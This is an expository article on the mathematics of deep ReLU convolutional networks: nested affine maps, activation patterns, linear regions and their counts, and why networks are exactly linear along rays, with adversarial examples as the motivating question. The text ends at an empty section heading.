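# Deep convolutional networks as nested functions, and why they respond linearly in some input directions

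## A convolutional network written as nested functions

A deep convolutional network is a kind of artificial neural network, best known for classifying images. It is a function that turns an array of numbers, usually the pixel values of an image, into a list of scores, one for each class the image might belong to, such as bird, bus or sofa. Each layer of the network computes weighted sums of the numbers it receives, applies a fixed function of one variable, the activation function, to each sum, and passes the results to the next layer. The network is called deep because it has many layers, and convolutional because most of them apply the same small pattern of weights at every position in the image. Training gradually adjusts the weights until the scores fit a large set of labelled examples, and after that the weights stay fixed.

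AlexNet, whose win in the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest set off the boom in deep learning, has five convolutional layers followed by three general ones, with 62 million adjustable numbers in all (Balestriero, Humayun and Baraniuk, *On the Geometry of Deep Learning*, 2024). In the contest, it had to assign each image, given as about 150,000 numbers, to one of 1,000 classes.

A change to an image that a person would barely notice can change which class a convolutional network scores highest. Tsuzuku and Sato (2018), in *On the Structural Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to the Directions*, start from one proposed cause, that these networks behave much like linear functions of their input. To judge that proposal, we need to know exactly where a network is linear and where it isn't, and much of this follows from how its layers are nested.

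### The composition formula

Let x be the input as one long column of numbers, so that a grey image of 64 by 64 pixels becomes a column of 4,096. A network with L layers is the nested function

```
f(x) = f_L( ... f_2( f_1(x) ) ... )
```

which mathematicians also write as f = f_L ∘ ... ∘ f_1. Every layer except the last has the form

```
f_k(z) = σ(W_k z + b_k)
```

Here z is the output of the previous layer, or x itself for the first layer. The matrix W_k holds the weights, the vector b_k holds the biases (one constant for each sum), and σ is the activation function, which acts on each entry separately. Each entry of a layer's output is called a "unit" or "neuron". The last layer has no activation function, so f_L(z) = W_L z + b_L.

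Conventions differ on whether the final layer has an activation. Petersen and Zech (2024), in *Mathematical theory of deep learning*, leave it off, while Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, gives every layer its own activation. Without a final activation, the network outputs raw class scores, which are easier to reason about.

The most common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero, so its graph consists of two straight pieces. The graph of the leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero, also has two straight pieces. The sigmoid and the SiLU (a smoothed ReLU) have curved graphs, so exact statements about straight pieces hold only approximately for them. Transformers, the architecture behind today's language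 models, contain layers of the form above, but Balestriero and colleagues warn that their piecewise analysis does not fully cover transformers.

A network with two inputs, small enough to evaluate by hand, will serve as the running example:

```
h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)
h2 = ReLU(x1 - x2)
g1 = ReLU(h1 - h2)
g2 = ReLU(h1 + h2 - 6)
output = g1 + g2
```

The network has three layers. The first layer's matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, -1), with no bias. The second layer's matrix has rows (1, -1) and (1, 1), with bias (0, -6). The third layer's matrix is the single row (1, 1). At the input (2, 1), the first layer gives h1 = ReLU(3) = 3 and h2 = ReLU(1) = 1. The second layer gives g1 = ReLU(2) = 2 and g2 = ReLU(-2) = 0. The third layer adds these, so the output is 2.

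### Linear, affine, and why the activations matter

A map of the form Wz + b is affine. Under the strict definition given by Berzal, a map A is linear if A(αu + βv) = αA(u) + βA(v) for all vectors u, v and all numbers α, β. Setting α and β to zero shows that a linear map must send zero to zero. An affine map sends zero to b, so it is linear only when b is zero.

For small changes to an input the distinction mostly disappears, because the constant cancels:

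```
(W(z + v) + b) - (Wz + b) = Wv
```

The change in the output depends on the step v, not on the starting point z, and doubling the step doubles the change. People usually mean this when they call a network "linear" over some range of inputs, even if it has biases.

Chaining affine maps gains nothing. Two of them in a row give

```
W_2(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2 = (W_2 W_1)x + (W_2 b_1 + b_2)
```

which is again a matrix times x plus a constant. Repeating the step for the third layer, the fourth and so on reduces a chain of any length to one affine map. Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *Mad Max*, call nonlinearities crucial for exactly this reason, and Petersen and Zech point out that an affine activation function would not help, since the whole network would still be affine.

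Without ReLUs, g1 in the running example becomes (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2) = 2·x2, and g2 becomes (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) - 6 = 2·x1 - 6. The output then collapses to 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 6 for every input. At (2, 1) this equals 0, whereas the real network outputs 2. The difference comes entirely from the ReLU in g2, which changes -2 to 0. The other three ReLUs have positive inputs and leave them unchanged.

### Convolution as a matrix

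A convolutional layer slides a small filter along its input and computes a weighted sum at each position, using the same weights each time. This is equivalent to multiplying the input by a particular kind of matrix.

Take a signal of four pixels arranged in a circle, so that the first pixel follows the last, and the filter (1, -1). At each position the filter subtracts the next pixel from the current one. As a matrix this is

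```
 1  -1   0   0
 0   1  -1   0
 0   0   1  -1
-1   0   0   1
```

The signal (3, 3, 5, 5) becomes (0, -2, 0, 2): zero where neighbours agree, something else where they differ. Every row of the matrix is the row above it moved one place to the right, with the entry that falls off the end reappearing at the start. Such a matrix is called circulant. (Deep learning software, and most papers, compute the sum without first reversing the filter, which a signal-processing textbook would do. Nothing here depends on it.)

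*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) extends the pattern to images. For a two-dimensional image with one channel, the matrix is doubly circulant, meaning that its blocks are arranged in a circulant pattern and each block is itself circulant. Real layers have several channels, such as red, green and blue at the input and perhaps hundreds deeper in the network. With m channels in and m out, the full matrix is an m by m grid of doubly circulant matrices, one for each pair of input and output channels.

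So the composition formula still holds for a convolutional layer, but the choice of W is restricted. Petersen and Zech describe two common restrictions on a weight matrix, and convolution imposes both. Sparsity fixes certain entries at zero, and weight sharing forces certain entries to be equal. For a 64 by 64 grey image and a 3 by 3 filter, the matrix has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million entries. Each row has at most nine non-zero entries, all taken from the same nine filter weights. In a general layer of the same size, all 16.8 million entries can vary independently. Balestriero and Baraniuk note that the bias is typically restricted too, taking a single value across all positions of a channel.

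Wrapping the image round from its right edge to its left is a convenient simplification. Practical layers either skip the outputs at the border or surround the image with zeros. In the four-pixel example, zero padding would change the last row of the matrix to (0, 0, 0, 1). Sedghi and colleagues treat the wrap-around version as an approximation to these layers and say it has become standard in theoretical work. *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) stresses that zero padding produces a different matrix, constant along its diagonals but not circulant, for which the exact link between convolutions and wave patterns does not hold.

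### Pooling, normalisation and skip connections

Most convolutional networks contain a few other components, and each of them fits the scheme, though not all in the same way.

Average pooling shrinks an image by replacing each small block of pixels with its mean. On a four-pixel signal, averaging in pairs means multiplying by the matrix with rows (½, ½, 0, 0) and (0, 0, ½, ½). Average pooling is therefore linear, and Tsuzuku and Sato treat it as a special case of convolution.

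Max pooling keeps the largest number in each block. No single matrix does this, but once the position of the largest entry in each block is known, max pooling just copies those entries, which is a linear operation. In this respect it behaves like an activation function. *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022) compares it to a ReLU: the position of the largest entry determines which linear rule max pooling applies, just as the sign of the input does for a ReLU. Max pooling can also be built from ReLUs and affine maps, because max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a - b). Balestriero and Baraniuk count it as a separate layer, alongside the layers that combine convolution and activation.

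Batch normalisation rescales each channel to keep its mean and spread steady. During training, the mean and spread come from the current batch of images, so the output for one image depends on the others. At test time, both are fixed. With stored mean m, stored spread s, learned scale c and learned shift e, the layer computes c(u - m)/s + e, which is affine in u. When it directly follows a convolution, it only multiplies the filter by c/s and changes the bias. Tsuzuku and Sato state as a proposition that, at test time, a convolution followed by batch normalisation equals another convolution.

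A skip connection carries a layer's input past the layer and adds it to the output. In the simplest form that Balestriero and Baraniuk study, a layer computes

```
z_new = V z + ReLU(W z + b) + c
```

where V is the matrix of the skip path (often V just copies z) and c is a constant. This is not literally an affine map followed by an activation. It is easy to turn into one, since any number satisfies z = ReLU(z) - ReLU(-z). A slightly wider layer can pass z along as a pair of ReLU units and let the next affine map put it back together. The network remains a chain of affine maps and ReLUs, only a wider one.

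### Logits and probabilities

The outputs of the last affine map are called logits. A classifier usually turns them into probabilities with the softmax function, which replaces logit z_i with e^(z_i) divided by the sum of e^(z_j) over all classes j. The results lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) write Z(x) for the logits and F(x) = softmax(Z(x)) for the probabilities.

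Claims that a network is linear refer to its logits, because softmax is nonlinear and flattens as probabilities approach 0 or 1. With two classes and logits (2, 0), the first class gets a probability of 0.88. At (4, 0) it gets 0.98, and at (6, 0) it gets 0.998. The logit rises by 2 each time, but the probability rises by 0.10 and then by less than 0.02. A plot of the probability can therefore bend even when the logits change linearly. Using logits doesn't change the predicted class, because the class with the largest logit also has the largest probability.

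### Gradient, Jacobian and singular values

The Jacobian of f at x is the matrix J(x) whose entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a very small step v, f(x + v) is close to f(x) + J(x)v. If f has only one output, the Jacobian has a single row, which is the gradient. For an affine map, the Jacobian is W at every point.

For a nested function the chain rule multiplies the layers' Jacobians together. Katende (2026), in *A Unified Matrix-Spectral Framework for Stability and Interpretability in Deep Learning*, gives the standard form:

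```
J(x) = W_L D_(L-1)(x) W_(L-1) ... D_1(x) W_1
```

Each D_k(x) is a diagonal matrix that holds the slopes of the activation functions in layer k. For ReLU, the slope is 1 where the unit's input is positive and 0 where it is negative. At exactly zero, the slope is undefined and the formula does not apply. In the running example at (2, 1), every unit has slope 1 except g2, which has slope 0, and the product is (0, 2). Computing the output directly confirms this, since moving to (2, 1.01) raises it from 2 to 2.02 and moving to (2.01, 1) leaves it at 2.

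Any matrix A has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular vectors, that it maps to outputs that are also perpendicular (or zero). The singular values are the factors by which A stretches a step along each of these directions, and the largest is the most that A can stretch any vector. For the gradient (0, 2), the largest singular value is 2, in the direction (0, 1), and the perpendicular direction (1, 0) has a factor of zero. At this input point, the toy network is therefore sensitive to x2 but not to x1.

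That holds only nearby. At (5, 1), which differs from (2, 1) in x1 alone, the output is 6.

### Small perturbations and adversarial examples

A perturbation is a vector v added to an input. Its ℓ2 size is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and its ℓ∞ size is the largest absolute change to any single entry. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning one greyscale pixel from black to white has size 1 on both measures. Changing all 150,000 numbers of an ImageNet picture by 0.01 is a smaller perturbation than that in ℓ∞, where its size is 0.01, but a larger one in ℓ2, where its size is 0.01 × √150,000, or about 3.9. Carlini and Wagner say that no measure matches human perception perfectly, and they decline to pick a best one.

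An adversarial example is an input that has been deliberately altered slightly so that the network gives a wrong answer. Petersen and Zech define this for two classes, say panda and wombat, using a "ground-truth" classifier that stands for human judgement and can also label an image as neither. An altered input x' is an adversarial example to x, with perturbation δ, if x' lies within distance δ of x, if the ground truth puts both in the same class (and that class is not "neither"), and if the network classifies x correctly and x' wrongly. The second condition excludes alterations that actually turn the panda into a wombat. It only requires that people would label x' the same way as x, so x' can be a photograph plus a little computed noise, which a camera would not produce. A network that classifies every genuine photograph correctly can therefore still have adversarial examples.

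Carlini and Wagner further separate targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong class, from untargeted ones, which accept any. Either way, the attack succeeds when the logit of a wrong class overtakes the logit of the right one somewhere between x and x + v, and is still ahead at x + v. What matters is how the logits change on the way. So fix an input x and a direction d, and write

```
φ(t) = f(x + t d)
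```

for the outputs at distance t along the line, with d of length 1. If f were a single affine map Wx + b, φ(t) would equal f(x) + t·Wd and every logit would change at a constant rate for as long as one cared to continue. For a chain of affine maps with ReLUs in between, how does φ(t) change as t moves away from zero?

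## Why the nested function is linear in pieces

A ReLU either keeps a number or replaces it with zero, which is the same as multiplying it by 1 or 0. Multiplying by a constant is linear, so a ReLU network is nonlinear only because the constant at each unit depends on the input. As long as every unit has the same constant at x + t·d as at x, φ(t) is a single affine function of t.

### Fixing the activation pattern

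Let u_k = W_k z_(k-1) + b_k be the numbers that enter the activations of layer k, where z_(k-1) is the previous layer's output and z_0 = x. For a given input, write down a 1 for every unit whose entry of u_k is positive ("on") and a 0 for every other unit ("off"). This record, taken over all hidden layers (every layer but the last), is the activation pattern. Layer k's part of it forms the diagonal of D_k, the matrix of slopes in the chain-rule formula. Then

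```
ReLU(u_k) = D_k u_k
```

holds exactly, both at x and at any other input with the same pattern. Substituting this into a network of three layers, one layer at a time, gives

```
z_1  = D_1 W_1 x + D_1 b_1
z_2  = D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x + D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + D_2 b_2
f(x) = W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 W_1 x + (W_3 D_2 W_2 D_1 b_1 + W_3 D_2 b_2 + b_3)
```

The bracket doesn't contain x, so f is affine over the inputs that share the pattern. The matrix in front of x is the Jacobian J from the chain rule. J is the same for all these inputs, so J·v is the exact change in the output for any step v from one of them to another, not just for very small steps. The same substitution works for any number of layers.

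In *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks*, Alexandr and Montúfar (2025) give the general formulas for the matrix and the constant, and write each entry of the matrix as a sum over paths. A path runs from one input to one output through one unit in each hidden layer. Each path contributes the product of its weights if all its units are on, and zero otherwise.

In the toy network at (2, 1), only g2 is off. So D_1 is the identity matrix, D_2 has diagonal (1, 0), and the Jacobian written out in full is

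```
(1  1) · | 1  0 | · | 1  -1 | · | 1   1 |  =  (0  2)
         | 0  0 |   | 1   1 |   | 1  -1 |
```

D_2 multiplies the network's only non-zero bias, the -6 in g2, by zero, so the output has no constant term. The input x1 reaches the output through h1 and g1 with weight +1 and through h2 and g1 with weight -1, so its contributions cancel. The two paths from x2 both have weight +1, so the output is 2·x2.

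### The triangle around (2, 1)

Once we fix the states of the earlier units, the condition for each unit to be on or off is a linear inequality in x. For the pattern at (2, 1), the conditions are

```
h1 on:   x1 + x2 > 0
h2 on:   x1 - x2 > 0
g1 on:   (x1 + x2) - (x1 - x2)     = 2·x2      > 0
g2 off:  (x1 + x2) + (x1 - x2) - 6 = 2·x1 - 6  ≤ 0
```

The condition on h1 follows from those on h2 and g1. The other three reduce to 0 < x2 < x1 ≤ 3, a triangle with corners (0, 0), (3, 0) and (3, 3). Throughout this triangle the output is 2·x2, so it is constant along x1 and has slope 2 along x2.

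If x2 stays at 1 and x1 increases from 2, the output stays at 2 until x1 reaches 3, where g2 switches on. After that the output is 2·x1 - 4, which explains the value of 6 at (5, 1). We cannot predict this change from the Jacobian at (2, 1), because the zero in D_2 removes every path through g2.

The set of inputs that share one activation pattern is a linear region. Since a finite list of linear inequalities defines it, it is always a convex polytope, a flat-sided shape that contains the whole straight segment between any two of its points (and that may extend to infinity). The toy network has nine of them:

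| Units on | Inputs | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ x2 | 0 |
| h2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and 0 < x1 - x2 ≤ 6 | 0 |
| h2, g2 | x1 + x2 ≤ 0 and x1 - x2 > 6 | x1 - x2 - 6 |
| h1, g1 | 0 < x1 + x2 ≤ 6 and x1 ≤ x2 | x1 + x2 |
| h1, g1, g2 | x1 + x2 > 6 and x1 ≤ x2 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 6 |
| h1, h2 | -x1 < x2 ≤ 0 and x1 ≤ 3 | 0 |
| h1, h2, g2 | -x1 < x2 ≤ 0 and x1 > 3 | 2·x1 - 6 |
| h1, h2, g1 | 0 < x2 < x1 ≤ 3 | 2·x2 |
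| all four | 0 < x2 < x1 and x1 > 3 | 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 6 |

The boundary of a first-layer unit is a straight line, but the boundary of g2 bends because the input to g2 depends on which first-layer units are on. The g2 boundary follows the line x1 = 3 where h1 and h2 are both on, x1 + x2 = 6 where only h1 is on, and x1 - x2 = 6 where only h2 is on.

*On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) defines a linear region differently, as a maximal connected set on which the function is linear. Neighbouring patterns with the same affine map therefore merge into one region. By that definition the toy network has six regions, because the three patterns above that give 0 merge, and so do the two that give 2·x1 + 2·x2 - 6. A merged region need not be convex. For example, the output is 0 at (-2, 2) and (2, 0) but 1 at their midpoint, (0, 1).

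### How many regions depth makes possible

A ReLU network with N hidden units has 2^N conceivable patterns, so it has at most 2^N regions. This gives 16 for the toy network, but its layout allows at most 4 + 3 + 3 + 1 = 11. If h1 and h2 are both on, four patterns are possible in the second layer. If only one of them is on, the second layer receives points along a single line, which its two units can cut into at most three pieces. If both are off, the second layer always receives (0, 0), so only one pattern is possible there. Plate, Ganzer and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks*, give the general form of this sharper bound, which they credit to Serra and colleagues (2018).

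We can calculate the maximum number of regions exactly for a single hidden layer. Each unit cuts the input space in two along a hyperplane (a line if there are two inputs, a plane if there are three), so *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) reduces the problem to the classical question of how many pieces n hyperplanes can cut a space into. With n units and n0 inputs, the maximum is the sum of the binomial coefficients "n choose j" for j from 0 to n0. Twenty units on two inputs give at most 1 + 20 + 190 = 211 regions, far fewer than their 2^20 possible on/off combinations (just over a million).

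Several layers can produce many more linear pieces than one layer can, which Montúfar and colleagues explain by folding. The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x) folds the number line at zero, so 3 and -3 land on the same point and later layers treat them identically. If a later layer creates a boundary between linear pieces, that boundary therefore appears twice in the original space, just as one cut through folded paper leaves two slits. Taking the absolute value of both coordinates of a plane lays its four quadrants on top of each other, so one later boundary appears four times.

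A small example shows how quickly this grows. The function

```
T(x) = ReLU(2x) - ReLU(4x - 2)
```

rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to ½, and falls back to 0 as x goes from ½ to 1. It folds the interval in half and stretches it to its original length. T(T(x)) has four straight pieces between 0 and 1, T(T(T(x))) has eight, and ten nested copies have 1,024. Those ten copies need only 20 units, two per layer. A single hidden layer of 20 units on one input can produce at most 21 pieces.

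For networks with more inputs, Montúfar and colleagues derived a lower bound on the maximum number of linear regions. Berzal states it for networks whose hidden layers all have at least n0 units, where n0 is the number of inputs. Each hidden layer except the last multiplies the bound by ⌊units in the layer ÷ n0⌋^n0, where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and the last multiplies it by the single-layer sum. With two inputs and ten hidden layers of four units, the maximum is at least 4^9 × 11, or about 2.9 million regions. A single layer with the same total of 40 units can produce at most 821.

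### How many regions networks have in practice

These constructions use carefully chosen weights. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) studied networks with random weights, as at the start of training. They proved that the average number of regions along a line segment in these networks is roughly proportional to the segment's length times the number of units, however those units are divided into layers.

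Their intuition is that, under any reasonable initialisation, the input u of one unit changes at a moderate rate along the segment, so it cannot swing repeatedly across its whole range. If the biases are sufficiently spread out, u will usually cross the unit's threshold only a few times, even deep in the network. Each unit therefore adds a roughly constant number of boundaries, and the counts add across layers rather than multiply. In their experiments, the count along a line also stayed close to the number of units during training.

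Montúfar and colleagues argued that their high region counts do not depend on one exact setting of the weights. Every region has some volume, so a small enough change to the weights cannot remove any. Random weights therefore have a nonzero probability of reaching such a count, though they noted that this probability may be very small. Hanin and Rolnick took a sawtooth network similar to the nested T above, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to its weights and biases, and found that most of the structure disappeared. Both arguments are correct, but Hanin and Rolnick's is more relevant to a network that nobody designed to fold.

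*When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), a survey, summarises a companion result by Hanin and Rolnick on the number of regions in the whole input space. If N is larger than n0, the expected number is at most of the order (T·N)^n0 / n0!, where T is now a constant that depends on the network's parameters. The bound is the same for deep and shallow networks. If N is no larger than n0, the bound is of the order 2^N, which hardly restricts the number of regions. A network with 192 hidden units on images of 784 pixels is in the second case, so it may still have an enormous number of regions in total, even though any one line crosses few of them.

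When a network has only two inputs, a program can count every region. Plate and colleagues trained networks with five hidden layers of 25 units to reproduce a standard test surface with several peaks and valleys. Over five runs the networks averaged 6,717 regions, and 8,560 when training included a small penalty on the size of the weights. The 2^N bound for 125 units is about 4 × 10^37. A single layer of 125 units can have up to 7,876 regions, so depth did not greatly increase the count on this task.

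### How large the regions are

Within a region every unit's input is affine, so Hanin and Rolnick compute the distance from x to the nearest boundary by dividing the absolute value of each unit's input at x by the length of that input's gradient and taking the smallest result. At (2, 1) in the toy network, this gives 3/√2 for h1, 1/√2 for h2, and 2/2 for both g1 and g2. The smallest is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which is the distance to the line x1 = x2, where h2 switches off.

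In 2019 Hanin and Rolnick measured this distance at 10,000 random points for fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The average stayed between about 0.4/N and 1.5/N throughout training, and results were similar for real training or test images. For N = 192 hidden units, that is between 0.002 and 0.008. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing all 784 pixels by 0.01 has an ℓ2 size of 0.28, at least 35 times the average distance. A change that a person would barely notice can therefore move an image out of its region, but this depends on the direction of the change, because the distance is measured to the nearest boundary.

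(In a convolutional layer, every position in every channel is a separate unit, so one channel on a 64 by 64 image already contributes 4,096. Hanin and Rolnick say that their upper bounds extend to feed-forward networks with any pattern of connections, but they leave out the details.)

More recently, Joyce and Verschelde (2025), in *Computing Linear Regions in Neural Networks with Skip Connections*, tested whether different images share regions. They recorded the activation patterns of all training images and counted how many of 10,000 test images matched one. With four layers of eight units trained on MNIST, 9,970 did, on average over 50 networks. With three layers of 32 units, the number fell to 3,201. For networks of that second size trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs which they converted to grey, only about 7 of the 10,000 test images shared a region with any of the 50,000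 training images. These networks have only 96 hidden units, so in a network of practical size, almost every photograph probably has its own region and affine map.

### Skip connections and training without labels

Joyce and Verschelde also tested whether skip connections change the count. For each of six layouts with two inputs, they randomly initialised 50 networks with skip connections and 50 without, and counted all the regions exactly:

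| Layers × units per layer | Mean regions without skips | Mean regions with skips |
|---|---|---|
| 6 × 5 | 117.7 | 206.8 |
| 6 × 4 | 62.2 | 111.6 |
| 5 × 4 | 53.3 | 96.7 |
| 4 × 4 | 53.5 | 71.5 |
| 3 × 6 | 115.7 | 137.6 |
| 3 × 4 | 42.4 | 52.3 |

All six differences were statistically significant. The increase was about 20 per cent with three layers and 75 to 80 per cent with five or six, although the deeper layouts also had more skip connections. The paper suggests, but does not prove, that a layer after a skip can place its boundaries using two earlier layers instead of one, which makes those boundaries more likely to cut existing regions. The bottleneck in the toy network may also matter, because a skip connection can carry information past a layer whose units are all off. The difference also persisted through training in another experiment with five hidden layers of four units. It is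 unknown how much of the difference remains in networks with thousands of units.

The training method also matters. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared ordinary training on labelled images with self-supervised training, which uses no labels and rewards a network for giving similar outputs for two altered copies of the same image. Some self-supervised methods, such as SimCLR, also push the outputs for different images apart, while others, such as SimSiam, do not. Muthivhi and van Zyl used the same basic network for every method on a given dataset. Since nobody can list all the regions in 784 dimensions, they counted those on a flat two-dimensional slice through three images from different classes.

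On MNIST, the ordinary classifier had 12,817 regions and 88.0 per cent accuracy, SimCLR had 4,297 regions and 83.5 per cent, and SimSiam had 3,653 regions and 79.2 per cent. The gap in region count was wider on Fashion-MNIST, which has pictures of clothing. There the classifier had 78,178 regions and 80.1 per cent accuracy, and SimCLR had 8,080 regions and 75.7 per cent.

Part of this gap reflects the difference in accuracy. At the same accuracy of about 84 per cent, SimCLR had 4,297 regions and a label-based method had 7,200, a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3. MoCo, another method without labels, is a clear exception, with 8,731 regions on MNIST and an accuracy of only 66.4 per cent. So training without labels often leaves fewer regions, but not always, and the number of regions does not reliably rise or fall with accuracy.

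The count was more informative about outright failure. When Muthivhi and van Zyl removed a component that SimSiam needs, the network collapsed, which means it gave nearly the same output for every image. After about 150 training steps, only roughly 5 per cent of the original regions were left. The usual warning sign is a fall in the spread of the outputs, but that spread began to decline gradually only around step 400.

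### How much the slope changes at a boundary

A region count treats all boundaries alike, but some of them hardly affect the output. Suppose a step crosses the boundary of a single unit. Let a be the slope of the network's output with respect to that unit's activation, and let r be the rate at which the unit's input changes along the step. The slope of the output along the step then changes by

```
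a · |r|
```

When the toy network's input moves along x1 through g2's boundary at x1 = 3, a is 1 and r is 2, so the slope goes from 0 to 2. If the weight from g2 to the output were 0.01 instead of 1, the slope would go from 0 to 0.02, and the output at (5, 1) would be 2.04 instead of 6. The network would still have the same nine patterns with the same boundaries, but it would be almost linear across this one. By the formula, the change in slope also depends on the direction of the step. A step along x2 near this boundary does not change g2's input, so r is 0 and the slope along x2 is 2 on both sides.

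In one example, Plate and colleagues simplified a random network with two hidden layers and 107 regions. They removed units that were almost always off, merged units that behaved alike, and adjusted others to be always on. The resulting network had 44 regions, but its output matched the original's with an R² of 0.998, where 1 means perfect agreement.

Plate and colleagues found the same thing in their trained networks. The original networks had 6,717 regions on average and fitted the test surface with an R² of 0.9997. Smaller networks trained from scratch to imitate them had only 4,321 regions but fitted almost as well, with an R² of 0.9994. The researchers made a second set of small networks by deleting units with small weights and briefly retraining. These had more regions than the first set, 5,154, but fitted much worse, with an R² of 0.864. Plate and colleagues also cite Gamba and colleagues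 (2022), who found that many neighbouring regions in trained networks have similar affine maps.

A perturbation can therefore cross many boundaries and still produce a nearly straight response, while a single crossing with large a and r can bend the response sharply. To measure how nonlinear a network is along a step, we need the number of slope changes, their sizes, and whether they add up or cancel.

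### Smooth activations

Networks with smooth activations have no exactly linear pieces. For example, softplus, ln(1 + e^z), is a smooth approximation of ReLU whose slope is the sigmoid s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(-z)), which lies strictly between 0 and 1. The matrices D_k hold these slopes instead of zeros and ones, and they generally change a little whenever the input does. The masked product is still the Jacobian at x, but it gives only a first-order approximation of the network near x.

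For a network with one output, Taylor's theorem gives

```
f(x + v) = f(x) + J(x)v + R
R = ½ · q(c)   for some c between 0 and 1
```

where q(t) is the second derivative of f(x + t·v) with respect to t. If the second derivative of f in any direction of length 1 is at most M in absolute value along the step, then |R| ≤ ½·M·|v|², with |v| the ℓ2 length of v. Halving the step halves the linear term J(x)v but divides the bound on the error by four.

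We can also see where the error comes from. Differentiating z = σ(u) twice along the step gives σ''(u)·r² + σ'(u)·u'', where r is again the rate of change of u, and u'' is curvature inherited from earlier layers. Working back through the layers leaves one term for each hidden unit:

```
q = sum over hidden units of  a · σ''(u) · r²
```

The same a and r appear as at a ReLU boundary. A smooth unit's slope changes over a range of inputs, whereas a ReLU's slope changes at a single input value.

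For softplus, σ'' is s(1 - s), which is never more than ¼. At z = 0, a softplus unit has value 0.6931 and slope 0.5. A step of 0.1 takes it to 0.7444, while the linear prediction is 0.7431, an error of 0.0012. A step of 1 takes it to 1.313, while the prediction is 1.193, an error of 0.12. Making the step ten times as long therefore makes the error nearly a hundred times as large. At z = 5, σ'' is only about 0.007, so the unit is almost exactly linear there. Most of the curvature of a softplus network thus comes from units whose inputs are near zero, which is also where a ReLU network would have its boundaries.

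## Lines along which a network is exactly linear

Finding where a ReLU network bends along a line normally requires computing the boundaries that the line crosses. For lines that start at the origin (the all-zero input), the composition formula gives much of the answer before any boundaries are computed.

### Networks without biases

Set every bias to zero, so that each hidden layer computes ReLU(W_k z). For any positive number a,

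```
ReLU(a·u) = a·ReLU(u)
```

because multiplying by a positive number never changes a sign. Matrices pass the factor through as well, since W(a·z) = a·Wz. If the input is a·x instead of x, every layer's output is therefore a times what it was before, and at the end

```
f(a·x) = a·f(x)   for every a > 0
```

This property is called positive homogeneity of degree one. Mohan, Kadkhodaie and colleagues give this proof in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks* (2019). They add that skip connections preserve the property, because adding or concatenating layers is linear. Leaky ReLU and both kinds of pooling also preserve it, as does batch normalisation at test time if it adds no constant.

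The input to each unit is also multiplied by a, so it keeps its sign, and x and a·x have the same activation pattern. The linear region around x therefore contains the whole ray from the origin through x, which makes it a cone (a wedge, if there are two inputs). With no biases, the masked product has no constant term either, which leaves

```
f(x) = J(x)x
```

Finkel, Fu and Wu (2026) study these cones in *Canonical activation patterns and ReLU pattern varieties*. They prove that, for almost every choice of weights, a small enough change to the weights does not change which patterns occur.

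Removing the -6 from the toy network turns its nine regions into five wedges. The point (2, 1) lies in the wedge 0 < x2 < x1, where the output is 2·x1 + 2·x2, so along the ray t(2, 1) the output is 6t for t > 0. On the opposite ray both first-layer units are off and the output is 0, whereas a linear function would give -6 at (-2, -1). The network is linear along each ray from the origin, but the slope along a line through the origin can change there.

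If black pixels have the value zero, moving an image along its ray changes only its brightness and contrast. This multiplies all the logits of a bias-free classifier by the same positive number, so their order never changes. A perturbation that changes the class must therefore point in some other direction, where a bias-free network can be as nonlinear as any other.

### Networks with biases

With the -6 restored, the toy network on the ray t(2, 1) has h1 = 3t, h2 = t, g1 = 2t and g2 = ReLU(4t - 6). For positive t, only g2 changes state, at t = 1.5, so the output is 2t up to that point and 6t - 6 for all larger t.

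Every ReLU network eventually becomes exactly linear along any ray. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, prove this from the fact that a network has finitely many linear regions, each of them convex. Once a ray leaves a convex region it cannot come back, so it can change region only finitely many times, and the last region must contain the rest of the ray. The ray need not start at the origin, so the argument also applies to a photograph plus an ever larger multiple of some perturbation.

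The final slope is easy to calculate. Taking the factor t out of each layer in turn shows that

```
f(t·x) with biases b  =  t · ( f(x) with biases b/t )
```

As t grows, the biases on the right shrink to zero. The slope along the ray therefore eventually equals the output of the bias-free network at x. For the toy network this is 6, as found above.

The proof doesn't give the distance at which a network becomes linear, and one with billions of regions might in principle change slope many times first. In *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) trained fully connected ReLU networks to reproduce simple functions, then fitted straight lines to their predictions outside the training range, along directions from the origin. The R² was always above 0.99, so the networks became nearly linear almost immediately outside that range. This held across different depths, widths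 and learning rates.

Xu and colleagues also prove how fast the slope converges for an idealised network with one hidden layer of infinitely many units and random initial weights, trained in infinitesimally small steps. At distance t, the slope differs from its final value by an amount of order 1/t.

Such networks extrapolate badly when the true function keeps curving. In the experiments, they failed on quadratic, cosine and square-root functions. They could extrapolate a linear function correctly only if the training data covered all directions from the origin. The errors were much larger when one input had been constant during training, or when some inputs had always been negative.

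### Confidence far from the data

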